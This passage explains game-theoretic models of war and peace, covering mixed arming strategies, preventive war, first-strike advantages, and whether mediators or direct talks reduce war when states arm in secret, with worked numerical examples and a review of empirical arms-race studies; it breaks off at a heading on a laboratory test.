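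In the middle range of costs, states have to vary their arms unpredictably, and Jackson and Morelli prove that three kinds of armament must appear. Doves have few arms and are sometimes attacked. Hawks have many and sometimes attack. Deterrents have enough to discourage a hawk, which is more than would be worth having against a less well-armed opponent. These labels refer only to levels of arms, although "hawk" usually means someone inclined to fight.

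Suppose that a state loses nothing by being a dove, 1 point by being a deterrent, and 3 points by being a hawk. War breaks out only when a hawk meets a dove, in which case the hawk gains 5 points on average compared with peace and the dove loses 10. Deterrents never fight, so they always lose 1 point. States will use all three levels only if doves and hawks also lose 1 point on average. For doves, the chance of meeting a hawk must therefore be 10 per cent. For hawks, the chance of meeting a dove must be 40 per cent, because they then gain 2 points on average from war, which reduces their loss from 3 to 1. The other 50 per cent are deterrents, and war occurs in 8 per cent of periods.

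Without deterrents, this mixture of hawks and doves would not last. If heavy arms were worth their cost against a dove, they would be worth even more against another hawk, because they would also prevent a war. Every state would then choose to be a hawk, leaving no doves to attack. Deterrents make hawks less successful, so some states choose to arm lightly.

Making weapons more effective can therefore reduce the risk of war. If a hawk gained 10 points from attacking a dove and the dove lost 20, only 5 per cent of states would be hawks and 20 per cent would be doves. War would occur in 2 per cent of periods instead of 8. But average spending on arms would rise slightly, from 0.8 to 0.9, because more states would choose to be deterrents.

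Jackson and Morelli also ask what happens if states can sometimes make a binding settlement, in which a dove pays a hawk just enough not to attack. Suppose this is possible half the time. A dove that meets a hawk then either pays 5 or fights and loses 10, so it loses 7.5 on average. Because being a dove is now safer, the share of hawks has to rise to 13.3 per cent to keep the three levels equally good. Disputes rise to 10.7 per cent of periods, while wars fall from 8 to 5.3 per cent. The states are no better off, since each still loses 1 point on average. In the full model, this holds until settlement becomes so likely that no state chooses to be a deterrent.

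The historical trends loosely fit this pattern. Jackson and Morelli used the Correlates of War data, a standard collection on armed conflict, for 1816 to 2000. Over that period, military disputes per country became more common, the share of the population in the armed forces came to vary more between countries, and wars per country became rarer. But the trend in wars was weak, and negotiated settlements became less common, which fits poorly with an explanation based on greater opportunities to settle. The number of countries and the technology of war also changed a great deal.

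Jackson and Morelli model governments as choosing their arms at random. They suggest that a state may have firm reasons for its choice that its rival cannot observe, so the choice is unpredictable only to outsiders. The randomness could also describe many states, each with a fixed policy. Their result depends on timing. In Powell's model, a state can respond to its rival's arms while those arms are fixed, which keeps the peace. Jackson and Morelli conclude that war is inevitable if some part of a state's arms is not yet fixed when its rival responds.

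### When a state expects to become weaker

Even if both states can see each other's arms, one may expect to lose its advantage. Let A's chance of winning a war be p this year and p′ from next year on. The discount factor is δ (written d in the repeated games above), and the prize again yields 1 a year.

If A fights now, it expects pv in every year, worth pv/(1 − δ) in total. If it waits, the most that B can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, B will concede only what A could get by fighting then, which is p′v a year and worth δp′v/(1 − δ) today. A therefore starts a preventive war if

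pv/(1 − δ) > 1 + δp′v/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

v(p − δp′) > 1 − δ.

Suppose v = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.6. A will attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.53. If it expects a fall to 0.5, fighting now is worth 4.8 to A, and waiting is worth at most 4.6. B would gladly promise A 0.49 a year forever, which would be worth 4.9 to A and leave B much better off than war would. But A could not rely on B to keep the promise once B was stronger.

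The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance fell from 0.6 to 0.55 next year and to 0.5 the year after, A would not attack. Waiting would be worth up to 4.96 in the first year, more than the 4.8 A could get by fighting, and the condition for war would not hold in the second year either. An arrangement that slows a shift in power can therefore prevent war even if the full shift eventually happens.

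More patient leaders are more likely to start a preventive war. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, A will attack if it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.57. Arlt notes that this differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patience helps states cooperate. A government that cares about the distant future has more to lose from both a broken agreement and a permanent decline.

### Arms that a rival cannot see

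Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that theories of preventive war usually treat a shift in power as something that simply happens, for example because one economy grows faster. They argue that most large and rapid shifts come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack before the new weapons are ready. This threat makes the investment not worth making, so peace prevails.

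Suppose B could spend 0.2 on a weapons programme. If B finishes it, B can demand an extra 0.3 from A. A preventive attack would destroy the programme and leave each side 0.1 worse off. If A can see the programme, A will attack, because losing 0.1 is better than losing 0.3. B knows this, so it does not start the programme.

If A cannot see the programme, peace is no longer certain. B would build if it were sure that A would not attack, and A would attack if it were sure that B was building. In equilibrium, B builds with probability 1/3 and A attacks with probability 1/3. A then expects to lose 0.1 whether it attacks or waits, and B does equally well whether it builds or not. Because A attacks without knowing whether B is building, two-thirds of its attacks hit a B that is not.

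This gets worse when A loses less by waging preventive war. If A's losses from an attack were only 0.05, B would build with probability 1/6, and five out of six attacks would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude from their fuller model that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely a state is to launch them against a country that isn't arming. They apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which followed years of suspicion about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

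Detection need not be perfect to prevent this. In the example, if A had a one-in-four chance of finding conclusive evidence in time, B would expect a gain of 0.225 from an undetected programme and a loss of 0.025 from being attacked. The net gain of 0.2 would only just cover the cost of building, so any better chance of detection would deter B. A could then safely wait for evidence. This calculation assumes that A never mistakes an innocent factory for a weapons plant, which real intelligence agencies cannot guarantee.

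### The advantage of striking first

War can also begin without any expected decline if there is a large advantage in striking first. Suppose A wins with probability f if it strikes first and s if B does. A will accept a share of the prize only if it is at least fv, and B will accept only if it keeps at least (1 − s)v. Both can be satisfied only if the two shares add up to no more than 1, which requires

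f − s ≤ (1 − v)/v.

When v is 0.8, the limit is 0.25. If A would win with probability 0.7 by striking first and 0.5 by striking second, A needs 0.56 of the prize and B needs 0.4. They can still agree, but the range of possible settlements is only 0.04 wide, compared with 0.2 when the order of attack makes no difference. If the probabilities are instead 0.75 and 0.45, A needs 0.6 and B needs 0.44, and no division makes both states safe from attack.

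The table shows how both limits change as war becomes more destructive. In the last column, A again has a 0.6 chance of winning now and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Share of the prize that survives war (v) | First-strike advantage that rules out a safe settlement | Future chance of winning below which A attacks now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | More than 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | More than 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | None is large enough | 0.44 |

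More destructive wars thus make both kinds of attack less attractive. But a successful surprise attack may also reduce the damage the attacker suffers. In that case, v would be higher for the side that strikes first, and the two states would be less safe than the limits in the table imply.

Fearon thinks a first-strike advantage would cause war by itself only under very unusual conditions. He thinks it is more likely to narrow the bargaining range, which makes other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome. In the example with a range of 0.04, B has to offer A between 0.56 and 0.60, so B may offer too little if it underestimates A's strength even slightly.

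### Do arms races precede war?

The models do not show which of these effects is common, so that has to be judged from historical evidence. Wallace's 1979 study covered 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. If the two groups were otherwise alike, this would be overwhelming evidence that arms races are dangerous.

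Critics attacked how Wallace counted wars and how he defined arms races. He treated each pair of opponents in a world war as a separate case, so a few large wars accounted for many of his 26 wars. His index of arms racing multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, so rates of 20 and 5 per cent scored the same as 10 and 10. In 1983 the political scientist Paul Diehl combined the related cases and required both states' spending to grow by at least 8 per cent a year over the three years before a dispute. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed such a build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars in his data began without one.

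Later studies partly supported Wallace. In 1997, Susan Sample found that mutual build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to escalate, though nuclear weapons seemed to weaken the effect. Wallace and Diehl had looked only at disputes, so they could not count arms races that prevented one from arising. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this by identifying arms races among long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. But in 2011, Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl showed that the connection depends heavily on the rivalry in which an arms race takes place.

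That finding points to the main difficulty, which is that states arm because they expect war. Suppose there are 100 pairs of states. Twenty are dangerous rivals, each with a 50 per cent chance of war, and 80 are mild rivals, each with a 5 per cent chance. Arming has no effect on these chances, but 16 of the dangerous pairs race, compared with 8 of the mild ones. On average, 35 per cent of the pairs that race will go to war, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Racing would appear to make war almost five times as likely, although it causes none of the wars. Studies that compare only established rivals reduce this bias but do not remove it, because some rivals are more dangerous than others and their governments may know this before researchers do.

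The measures also fit the theories poorly. Jackson and Morelli predict war between states with different levels of arms and peace between two heavily armed states. Studies of mutual build-ups will tend to select pairs in which both states are arming heavily, and may miss pairs in which one fails to keep up. Preventive war also depends on how leaders expect the balance of power to change, which past spending only partly reveals. A strong association between arms races and war would therefore not show which model is right.

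The evidence for deterrence is not especially strong either. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro find that even sharp increases in military spending produce only modest gains in deterrence. This may be because rivals arm in response, which offsets the extra weapons.

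## When an institution could guarantee peace

Each model so far fixes how states bargain, so a war in the model may result from the bargaining procedure. In the earlier example where only A knows whether it is strong or weak, B makes a single low offer and war breaks out half the time. Suppose an arbitrator instead proposes 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A strong A would win a war with probability 3/4 and so expects 0.6 from fighting. B would win half the time on average and expects 0.4. Neither gains by refusing the proposal, so there is no war.

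If v were 0.9 instead of 0.8, a strong A would insist on 0.675 and B on 0.45, and no fixed division could satisfy both. A more elaborate procedure might, such as several rounds of offers or a mediator who meets each side alone. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, makes it possible to study all such procedures at once by working out which outcomes any set of rules could produce.

Fey and Ramsay apply this method to disputes between states in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. In a crisis, unlike an election, no fixed rules determine who makes proposals or whether a state may attack after accepting one. Small differences in the rules a model assumes can change its conclusions. In the standard model of alternating offers, for example, a state cannot attack in a round when it makes an offer. When Leventoğlu and Tarar dropped that restriction, peaceful equilibria appeared.

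### The revelation principle

According to the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1979, any equilibrium outcome, under any rules, is also an outcome of a simpler game. In that game, players only report their private information, and each does best by being honest if the others are.

Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a small crisis between two states, A and B. A can challenge B for the prize or let B keep it. If A challenges, B gives in or resists, and if B resists, A backs down or fights. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war costs each state either 0.1 or 1.5, with equal probability. Each state knows only its own cost. In one equilibrium, A always challenges, B resists only if its cost is low, and if B resists, A fights only if its own cost is low.

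An institution could take the place of the crisis. Each state would privately report its cost, and the institution would impose the outcome that the crisis would have had.

| | B reports a low cost | B reports a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports a low cost** | War | B gives in |
| **A reports a high cost** | A backs down | B gives in |

If A's cost is low, it expects 0.75 from an honest report and 0.5 from a false one. If its cost is high, it expects 0.5 from an honest report and 0.05 from a false one. Neither A nor B gains by lying, because a false report only gives a state what it could have had in the original crisis by acting as if its cost were different, and in equilibrium it had already rejected that option.

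The principle is most useful for proving that something is impossible. If no system of honest reports can rule out war, then no summit, ultimatum or mediator can either.

### The condition for certain peace

A state's possible strengths are called its types. Suppose that types are independent, so a state cannot infer its rival's strength from its own, and that some procedure always avoids war. Strength affects what a state gets from fighting, but the disputed territory is worth as much to a weak state as to a strong one. Without war, a state's report about its strength can affect only its share of the territory. If one report brought a larger share on average than another, states of every type would make that report. For honesty to be an equilibrium, all types must therefore expect the same share.

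That share has to be enough for the strongest type, which can always walk away and fight. An offer may tell a state something about its rival and so change what it expects from war. But averaged over all the offers it might receive, its chance of winning is the same as it was at the start, so its average share must still be at least its initial expected payoff from war. The same holds for the other state, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. Peace can therefore be certain only if

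W(A) + W(B) ≤ 1,

where W(A) is what the strongest type of A expects from war before it learns anything about B, and W(B) is the equivalent for B.

When the condition holds, a simple institution can guarantee peace by proposing one fixed division that gives each state at least W. Every type of state accepts it, and since the division doesn't depend on what states report, none gains by lying.

Bester and Wärneryd (2006), in *Conflict and the Social Contract*, derive the same condition for states that can sign a binding contract, whereas in Fey and Ramsay's model either state can reject a settlement after seeing its terms. So when types are independent, the power to enforce a settlement would not guarantee peace where voluntary agreement cannot.

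A state can never expect more than v from a war, so every type will accept an equal split if war destroys at least half the prize. Bester and Wärneryd show that no procedure can guarantee peace if war destroys very little. Baliga and Sjöström say that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when states are unsure about the balance of power, but this is too strong as a general claim, because war may destroy half the prize or more.

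Once the condition fails, the risk of war can rise quickly. Bester and Wärneryd give an example in which each state has four equally likely possible strengths. A contract can guarantee peace if v is at most 0.71, but when v is 0.73, even the best possible contract leaves an 11 per cent chance of war. That chance rises to 41 per cent when v is 0.8 and 83 per cent when it is 0.9.

### Uncertainty about costs is easier to manage

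Suppose both states know that A would win with probability 0.6, but neither knows what war would cost the other. An arbitrator can then divide the prize 0.6 to 0.4. Each side gets as much as it would expect to win from a war without costs, so even a state with almost no costs of fighting has no reason to refuse. Fey and Ramsay conclude that uncertainty about costs, which they also interpret as uncertainty about resolve, never makes war unavoidable.

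But if costs may be as low as zero, any procedure that guarantees peace must give A exactly 0.6 on average, however resolute either side is. If resolute states got more, less resolute ones would imitate them, and only a risk of war could deter them. A state can therefore gain from its resolve only if there is some risk of war. Fey and Ramsay also show that, under any procedure, a state with lower costs does at least as well as one with higher costs, and faces at least as great a risk of war.

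Uncertainty about strength is harder to manage because both states can have good reason to be optimistic. Each may know that it is strong and think that the other is probably weak. Their expected chances of winning can then add up to more than 1.25, the limit given earlier for v = 0.8.

Fey and Ramsay give a historical example of each kind of uncertainty. In the 1930s, the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

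### An example with two strengths

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) uses a model in which each state is either strong or weak. Suppose that a strong state beats a weak one with probability 0.9, that equally strong states each win half the time, and that v is 0.8. A strong state then expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting a weak one and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting another strong one.

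Let q be the probability that a state's rival is strong. A strong state accepts an equal split if

0.5 ≥ 0.4q + 0.72(1 − q),

which requires q to be at least 0.69. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2013) derive this condition for an equal split in an earlier version of the paper. The general condition implies that no other procedure can do better. If q is 0.5, for instance, a strong state expects 0.56 from war, so peace would be certain only if the two states could share 1.12.

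| Probability that each state is strong | What a strong state expects from war | Total needed for certain peace | Highest v at which peace can be certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Peace is easier to guarantee when both states are more likely to be strong. A strong state is most tempted to fight, but it is less tempted if its rival is probably strong too. Bester and Wärneryd prove that this holds in general and compare it to the Roman maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war.

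However, a society of mostly weak states may be quite peaceful even if no institution can guarantee peace. If q were 0.01, the two states would need 1.43 between them for peace to be certain, but an equal split would fail only when at least one of them was strong, which happens about 2 per cent of the time.

### Why secret arming rules out a guarantee

So far the states' strengths have been fixed. Suppose instead that every state starts out weak and can become strong by secretly spending 0.1 on arms. No state would then arm with a probability of at least 0.69, the level at which the table seems to suggest peace would be certain. When peace is certain, strong and weak states expect the same share, so a state could secretly save the 0.1 without reducing its share, because its rival would not notice and would still be deterred.

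If neither state arms, however, either can arm secretly and attack, for an expected payoff of 0.72 − 0.1 = 0.62, which is more than half the prize. An unequal division would not solve this, because both states would need at least 0.62 to have no reason to attack. Peace therefore cannot be certain, whether or not the states arm. In an equilibrium of this game, at least one state must arm some of the time, and there must be some risk of war. An equal split between unarmed states would be safe only if arming cost at least 0.22.

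Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that in a large class of models, states have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their arms, even though this creates a risk of war. The states in these models start with no private information. Their own decisions about arming create the uncertainty that causes war, so an institution that cleared it up once would not prevent it from coming back.

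The argument depends on arms being secret, because a state that cut visible arms would lose the protection they give. Meirowitz and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a line from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine to deter attacks but has not yet told anyone about it.

### Correlated strengths and late refusals

Types are often not independent. If two rivals buy similar technology, for example, a state that finds its own weapons work well may infer that the other's do too. Suppose that half of all states are strong, but a strong state thinks its rival is strong with probability 0.8. It then expects only 0.464 from war, so it accepts an equal split. Such correlation can make it possible to guarantee peace when this would be impossible with independent types.

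Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism design goes to war*, study the opposite case, in which a state that expects a lot from war can infer that its rival expects little. Each state knows only its own payoff from war, and all pairs of payoffs that add up to less than 1, the value of the prize, are equally likely. Comparing the two states' claims can reveal exaggeration, since claims that add up to more than 1 can't both be true, but it doesn't deter it. No settlement can satisfy both claims, so the states fight, and a state that exaggerated gets the war payoff it could have had anyway. A procedure therefore has to reward states for being honest. Fey and Ramsay's proof implies that one that always kept the peace would have to give the states at least 4/3 of the prize on average.

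An institution could guarantee peace if states can refuse to take part but can't reject the result afterwards. A powerful third party could then give each state what it claims if the claims add up to at most 1, and otherwise give each its claim minus 1. Suppose A expects 0.4 from war, and B's expected payoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. If B claims honestly and A claims 0.5, A gets 0.5 five times out of six and −0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.33. A does better by honestly claiming 0.4, which it always gets. In equilibrium, both states claim honestly and neither is punished.

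Enforcement can therefore determine whether an institution can guarantee peace when the states' strengths are correlated, but not when they are independent. Fey and Ramsay note that Compte and Jehiel separately reached the same negative result for correlated information. Economists discuss that result in terms of each party's power to veto a settlement after seeing what it offers. A third party would have to be able to punish both states this severely, and few could.

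Fey and Ramsay's impossibility result would also no longer hold if war required both states to agree. But a state that is attacked can usually avoid war only by giving in, as Denmark did in 1940.

### Partial observation

Imperfect intelligence can still help. Suppose half of all states are strong, and a public report about each state's strength is right 90 per cent of the time. If both states appear strong, each is strong with probability 0.9, and an equal split is safe. If both appear weak, peace cannot be guaranteed, because a state that is in fact strong expects 0.69 from war, more than the half it would get from an equal split. If one appears strong and the other weak, peace still cannot be guaranteed. A strong state expects 0.69 against an opponent that appears weak and 0.43 against one that appears strong, and these add up to 1.12, more than the total of 1 available to divide. The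 reports make a guarantee possible in a quarter of all disputes, compared with none without them.

Bester and Wärneryd find more generally that better information makes peace easier to guarantee, if each addition to a state's strength improves its chance of winning less than the last. They think this may be why exchanging information was important to arms reductions during the Cold War. If states could observe each other's arms perfectly, the obstacle would disappear, because a strong state and a weak one could agree to any division that gave the strong one a share between 0.72 and 0.92.

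### Money and protection from outside

An outsider can also pay for peace. When half of all states are strong and arms are fixed, the two sides together need 1.12 from a prize worth 1, so a subsidy of 0.12 is enough if they receive it only when they settle. If they can arm secretly for 0.1, each needs 0.62, and the subsidy rises to 0.24. Fey and Ramsay warn that the subsidy needed can sometimes approach the value of the entire prize. Confiscating part of the prize from states that claim to be strong does not help when types are independent, because it leaves less to satisfy the strongest type.

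Protection that makes war less destructive may do harm, because it raises v and so makes fighting more attractive to both sides. Meirowitz and Morelli find that when states choose their own arms, interventions that indiscriminately reduce the destructiveness of war make conflict more likely. They conclude that natural forms of intervention are largely self-defeating because of the incentives they create, although more carefully designed ones can still promote peace.

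### Repeated disputes

If states expect more disputes, a state that starts a war can lose the benefits of future peace as well as what the war destroys. Suppose A and B divide a new prize of 1 every year, a war decides only that year's prize, and arms last one year and cost 0.1. They stay unarmed and split each prize equally, but after any attack they both arm and fight every year. A secret attack then gives the attacker 0.62 instead of 0.5 in the first year, but only 0.3 instead of 0.5 in each later year. The attacker gains nothing overall if the discount factor is at least 0.375, so patient states can keep the peace even though neither can see the other arm.

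That depends on the loser being able to fight again. If the winner of the first war kept the whole income forever, an attacker would expect 0.72 a year instead of 0.5 and would pay for its arms only once. A more patient state would then be more tempted to attack, as with preventive war.

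## Direct talks and mediation when states arm in secret

When states can arm in secret, no institution can guarantee peace, but some may make war less likely than others do. A state that expects disputes to end in a settlement has less to fear from entering a dispute heavily armed. An institution that is good at settling disputes may therefore encourage states to arm and make their disputes more dangerous. In their 2019 model, Meirowitz and colleagues compare bargaining without talks, bargaining after direct talks, and bargaining with a mediator.

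### Arming without talks

Each of two states first decides whether to become strong, at a cost k, or stay weak, and neither sees the other's choice. Governments do try to mislead each other about their strength. Meirowitz and colleagues mention Soviet parades of aircraft with dummy missiles, and the cardboard tanks that Serbian towns displayed during NATO bombing. Once both have chosen, the two states announce their demands at the same time. Incompatible demands lead to war, as in the game of claims described at the start, but here the states split anything left unclaimed equally.

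Take the earlier example with two strengths, where v is 0.8 and a strong state beats a weak one with probability p = 0.9. Fighting is then worth pv = 0.72 to a strong state against a weak one, 0.4 against another strong one, and only 0.08 to a weak state against a strong one. Let k be 0.16. Many of the model's results depend on a single ratio,

γ = (pv − 1/2)/(1/2 − v/2).

γ is what a strong state gains by fighting a weak rival divided by what it loses by fighting a strong one, both compared with accepting half the prize. Here γ is 0.22/0.10 = 2.2.

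Suppose strong states demand 0.72 and weak states demand 0.28. Two weak states leave 0.44 unclaimed and end up with half each. A strong state and a weak one settle at 0.72 and 0.28. Two strong states demand 1.44 between them and fight. If q is the probability that a state's rival has armed, the state can expect

0.72(1 − q) + 0.4q − 0.16 if it arms, and

0.5(1 − q) + 0.28q if it does not.

In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal. If the first were always larger, both states would arm for certain, and arming would no longer be worth its cost. If the second were always larger, neither would arm, and arming would be worth its cost. Setting the amounts equal gives 0.06 = 0.1q, so each state arms with probability 0.60. The general formula is q = γ − 2k/(1 − v).

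War breaks out when both states are strong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Joint welfare is the prize minus the expected costs of war and arms, or 1 − 0.36 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.736. A weak state cannot gain by bluffing. If it demanded 0.72, it would get that from a weak rival but would have to fight a strong one, so its average payoff would be 0.336, compared with 0.368 if it didn't bluff.

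This also applies when states do not choose their arms at random. Meirowitz and colleagues also interpret q as the amount a state invests in a military technology that works with probability q and costs qk. The rival may then see the investment, as long as it cannot see whether the technology worked.

### Why direct talks can backfire

Now suppose the states meet after arming but before making their demands. Each tells the other whether it is strong or weak, and neither can check the other's claim. They may then agree on a division, or the meeting may fail, and both make excessive demands and fight. Real talks can fail for reasons neither government chose. The article's example is the assassination of Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, which contributed to the failure of the Oslo peace process.

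First hold the probability of arming at 0.60. Without talks, strong states always fight each other. With talks, they can agree on an equal split in some fraction s of their meetings. But s cannot be too large, or weak states would claim to be strong. An honest weak state expects 0.368, as before. If it lies, it gets 0.72 from a weak rival. From a strong rival, it gets half the prize if the meeting succeeds and 0.08 if it fails. Its average is

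0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × [0.5s + 0.08(1 − s)] = 0.336 + 0.252s.

Weak states are honest because some risk of war remains, and honesty is worthwhile for them only if s is at most 0.127. Talks can therefore avert about 13 per cent of the wars between strong states, which lowers the overall probability of war from 0.36 to 0.31.

This benefit goes entirely to strong states. When two of them settle, each gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, while a weak state still gets 0.5 from a weak rival and 0.28 from a strong one. States that expect talks will therefore arm more often. The increase stops only when arming and staying weak are again equally good, which in the example requires

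q(1 − s) = 0.60.

The left side is the probability that a strong state ends up at war. It has to stay at 60 per cent, because the prospect of fighting another strong state limits the appeal of arming. If talks avert a tenth of the wars between strong states, q rises to 0.67. More states are then strong, and each is as likely to fight as before, so the overall probability of war is 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.40. Joint welfare falls to 0.707.

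The probability of arming cannot rise above about 0.69. Above that level, an equal split would guarantee peace, as shown earlier, and no state would pay for arms. If unequal pairs always settle at 0.72 and 0.28, the probability of arming lies between 0.60 and 0.69, and the probability of war between 0.36 and 0.41. States would arm even more often if strong states used the talks to get more than 0.72 from weak ones, or if some unequal pairs fought.

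These figures apply only if talks avert no more than about 13 per cent of wars between strong states. If talks were always as successful as they could be while keeping states honest, a state would gain from arming whenever q was below 0.69 but never when it was above, so the example would have no equilibrium of this kind.

### What a confidential mediator does differently

The mediator in this model has no information of her own, no money to offer and no power to enforce a settlement. She hears from each state in private, then proposes a division or walks away. Either state can reject her proposal. Henry Kissinger popularized a similar practice in the early 1970s, when he carried messages between governments in the Middle East. The mediator takes the states' arms as given and tries only to minimize the chance of war in the current dispute. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider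 procedures in which the states report their strength honestly.

The mediator's best procedure depends on how likely states are to be strong. The table shows what she does in the example once states have adjusted their arming to her presence.

| What the states report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.72 and 0.28 in 21 cases out of 22, and an equal split in the other |
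| Both strong | Proposes an equal split in 1 case out of 12, and otherwise walks away, which leads to war |

When the mediator proposes half, a strong state cannot tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Given the mediator's procedure, the rival is strong with probability 0.6875, so the state would expect 0.6875 × 0.4 + 0.3125 × 0.72 = 0.50 from fighting and is just willing to accept. In direct talks, a weak rival would already have admitted its weakness, and the strong state would insist on 0.72.

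Strong states gain 0.10 each time they settle with each other and lose 0.22 each time they accept half from a weak rival. The mediator chooses the probabilities so that these gains and losses cancel out, which leaves a strong state with the same average payoff as fighting every rival it met. A weak state gets an average of 0.29 from a strong rival instead of 0.28. Arming therefore brings a smaller benefit than it does without talks, and the probability that a state arms falls to 0.545.

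| | War if each state arms with probability 0.60 | Probability of arming in equilibrium | Probability of war in equilibrium | Joint welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.736 |
| Direct talks | 0.31 at best | 0.60 to 0.69 | 0.36 to 0.41 | 0.70 to 0.736 |
| Mediation | 0.25 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.771 |

When states change how much they arm in response to the kind of talks available, mediation is better than no talks, and direct talks are worse. Direct talks would be better than no talks if arming stayed the same.

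### Why the mediator need not think about arming

Meirowitz and colleagues compare a mediator who arrives after the states have armed, and who cares only about the present dispute, with an institution that can also recommend how often states should arm and that aims to maximise their joint welfare. They prove that both achieve the same welfare, the same probability of arming and the same probability of war, assuming that the institution has no private intelligence and cannot pay the states to settle.

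The mediator's problem and the problem of discouraging arms have the same solution. To get honest reports without causing more war than necessary, the mediator has to minimize what a weak state gains by pretending to be strong. She does this by giving strong states no more than they could get by fighting, and weak states as much as she can. The same payoffs also reduce what a weak state gains by becoming strong. No institution could give strong states less, because they can always fight.

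Giving the mediator power to enforce her decisions would not improve the result either. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani first proved this in *Mediation and Peace* (2015) for states whose strengths are fixed. In the example, an arbitrator with such power would give a strong state 0.71 and a weak one 0.29 every time. Without enforcement, a strong state that knew its rival was weak would refuse 0.71, since it could get 0.72 by fighting. The mediator instead proposes 0.72 for the strong state in 21 cases out of 22 and 0.50 in the other. This also averages 0.71, and the strong state would accept either proposal.

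### When there is something worth hiding

For states with fixed strengths, the mediator in the example improves on direct talks only if the probability that a state is strong is between 0.52 and 0.69. Above 0.69, the states can agree on an equal split without help. Below 0.52, a strong state offered half would refuse because it would think its rival was probably weak, so the mediator cannot use her secrecy and direct talks do equally well.

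A mediator can also help when war is more destructive. If v is below about 0.71 and p is still 0.9, γ is less than 1. Hörner and colleagues find that a mediator can then improve on direct talks whenever an equal split alone would not guarantee peace. The danger now is that a strong state will pose as weak, discover that its rival really is weak, and attack. The mediator can prevent this by sometimes proposing an unequal split to two weak states. A state that claims to be weak and is offered the smaller share then cannot tell whether its rival is strong or also weak, so a strong state has less to gain by posing as weak.

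In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (2010), Fey and Ramsay found that a mediator of this kind adds nothing if the states are uncertain only about each other's costs of fighting. Suppose both states know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost A 0.05 of the prize. A then expects a net 0.55 of the prize from war, whether B's costs are high or low. A will therefore refuse half the prize whatever it believes about B's costs, and the mediator gains nothing by keeping them secret. If A were uncertain about B's strength, its beliefs about that strength would affect how much it expected from war, and so which proposals it would accept.

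The value of confidentiality therefore depends on what the states are uncertain about. By this reasoning, a neutral mediator could have done little about Britain's uncertainty over Hitler's resolve in the 1930s, but might have helped more in 1973, when Egypt and Syria were unsure of Israel's strength.

Hörner and colleagues compare mediation mainly with simple talks, in which the two sides exchange messages once. Longer conversations might come closer to what a mediator can do. In simulations, they found no gain from a second round of messages, but they have not proved that further rounds would not help.

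### How much the results depend on the assumptions

In the example, the published proof that direct talks lead to more war applies only if arming costs between 0.151 and 0.168. States have some reason to arm at any cost below 0.22, so this interval is less than a tenth of the relevant range. It does not include the cost of 0.10 used in the earlier examples of secret arming. The results on mediation cover a wider range of costs. Meirowitz and colleagues also report that their findings hold under several changes to the model, including many levels of strength and a version in which slightly incompatible demands may still lead to a settlement.

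A more serious limitation is that the comparison assumes the states would bargain well without talks. The demand game also has an equilibrium in which both sides always demand everything. Both then always arm and fight, and joint welfare is only 0.48. For two hostile governments in that position, direct talks that reduced the probability of war to 0.40 would be a great improvement, even though the best outcome without talks would be better still. The theory therefore gives more reason to worry about talks between states that already settle most of their disputes than between states that settle hardly any.

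The mediator must also be able to walk away. In the example, she walks away from 11 out of 12 pairs of strong states, although she knows that both states would prefer an equal split to war. A mediator who cares about peace will be tempted to stay and propose that split. But if weak states expected her to stay, they would claim to be strong, and she could no longer rely on their reports. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator who cannot commit to leaving is no more effective than direct talks.

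The states may also try again by themselves after the mediator has left. They then know that both are strong, because she walks away only from such pairs. An equal split would give each of them 0.5 instead of 0.4. The theorem still holds if these second attempts are rare, because a mediator who can commit herself may walk away more often to compensate. In the example, it holds only if the probability that the states settle without her plus the probability that she is unable to walk away is at most 1/12, or about 0.083. Governments that stay in contact after a failed summit could easily exceed that limit.

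The evidence that real mediators can make this threat is mostly anecdotal. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed Gianluca Esposito of the Council of Europe, who had taken part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war. He told them that mediators understand the importance of a credible threat to quit if the parties persist with excessive demands. A reputation may help a professional mediator carry out such a threat, but it may do less for a foreign minister who needs a success before leaving office.

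### A laboratory test

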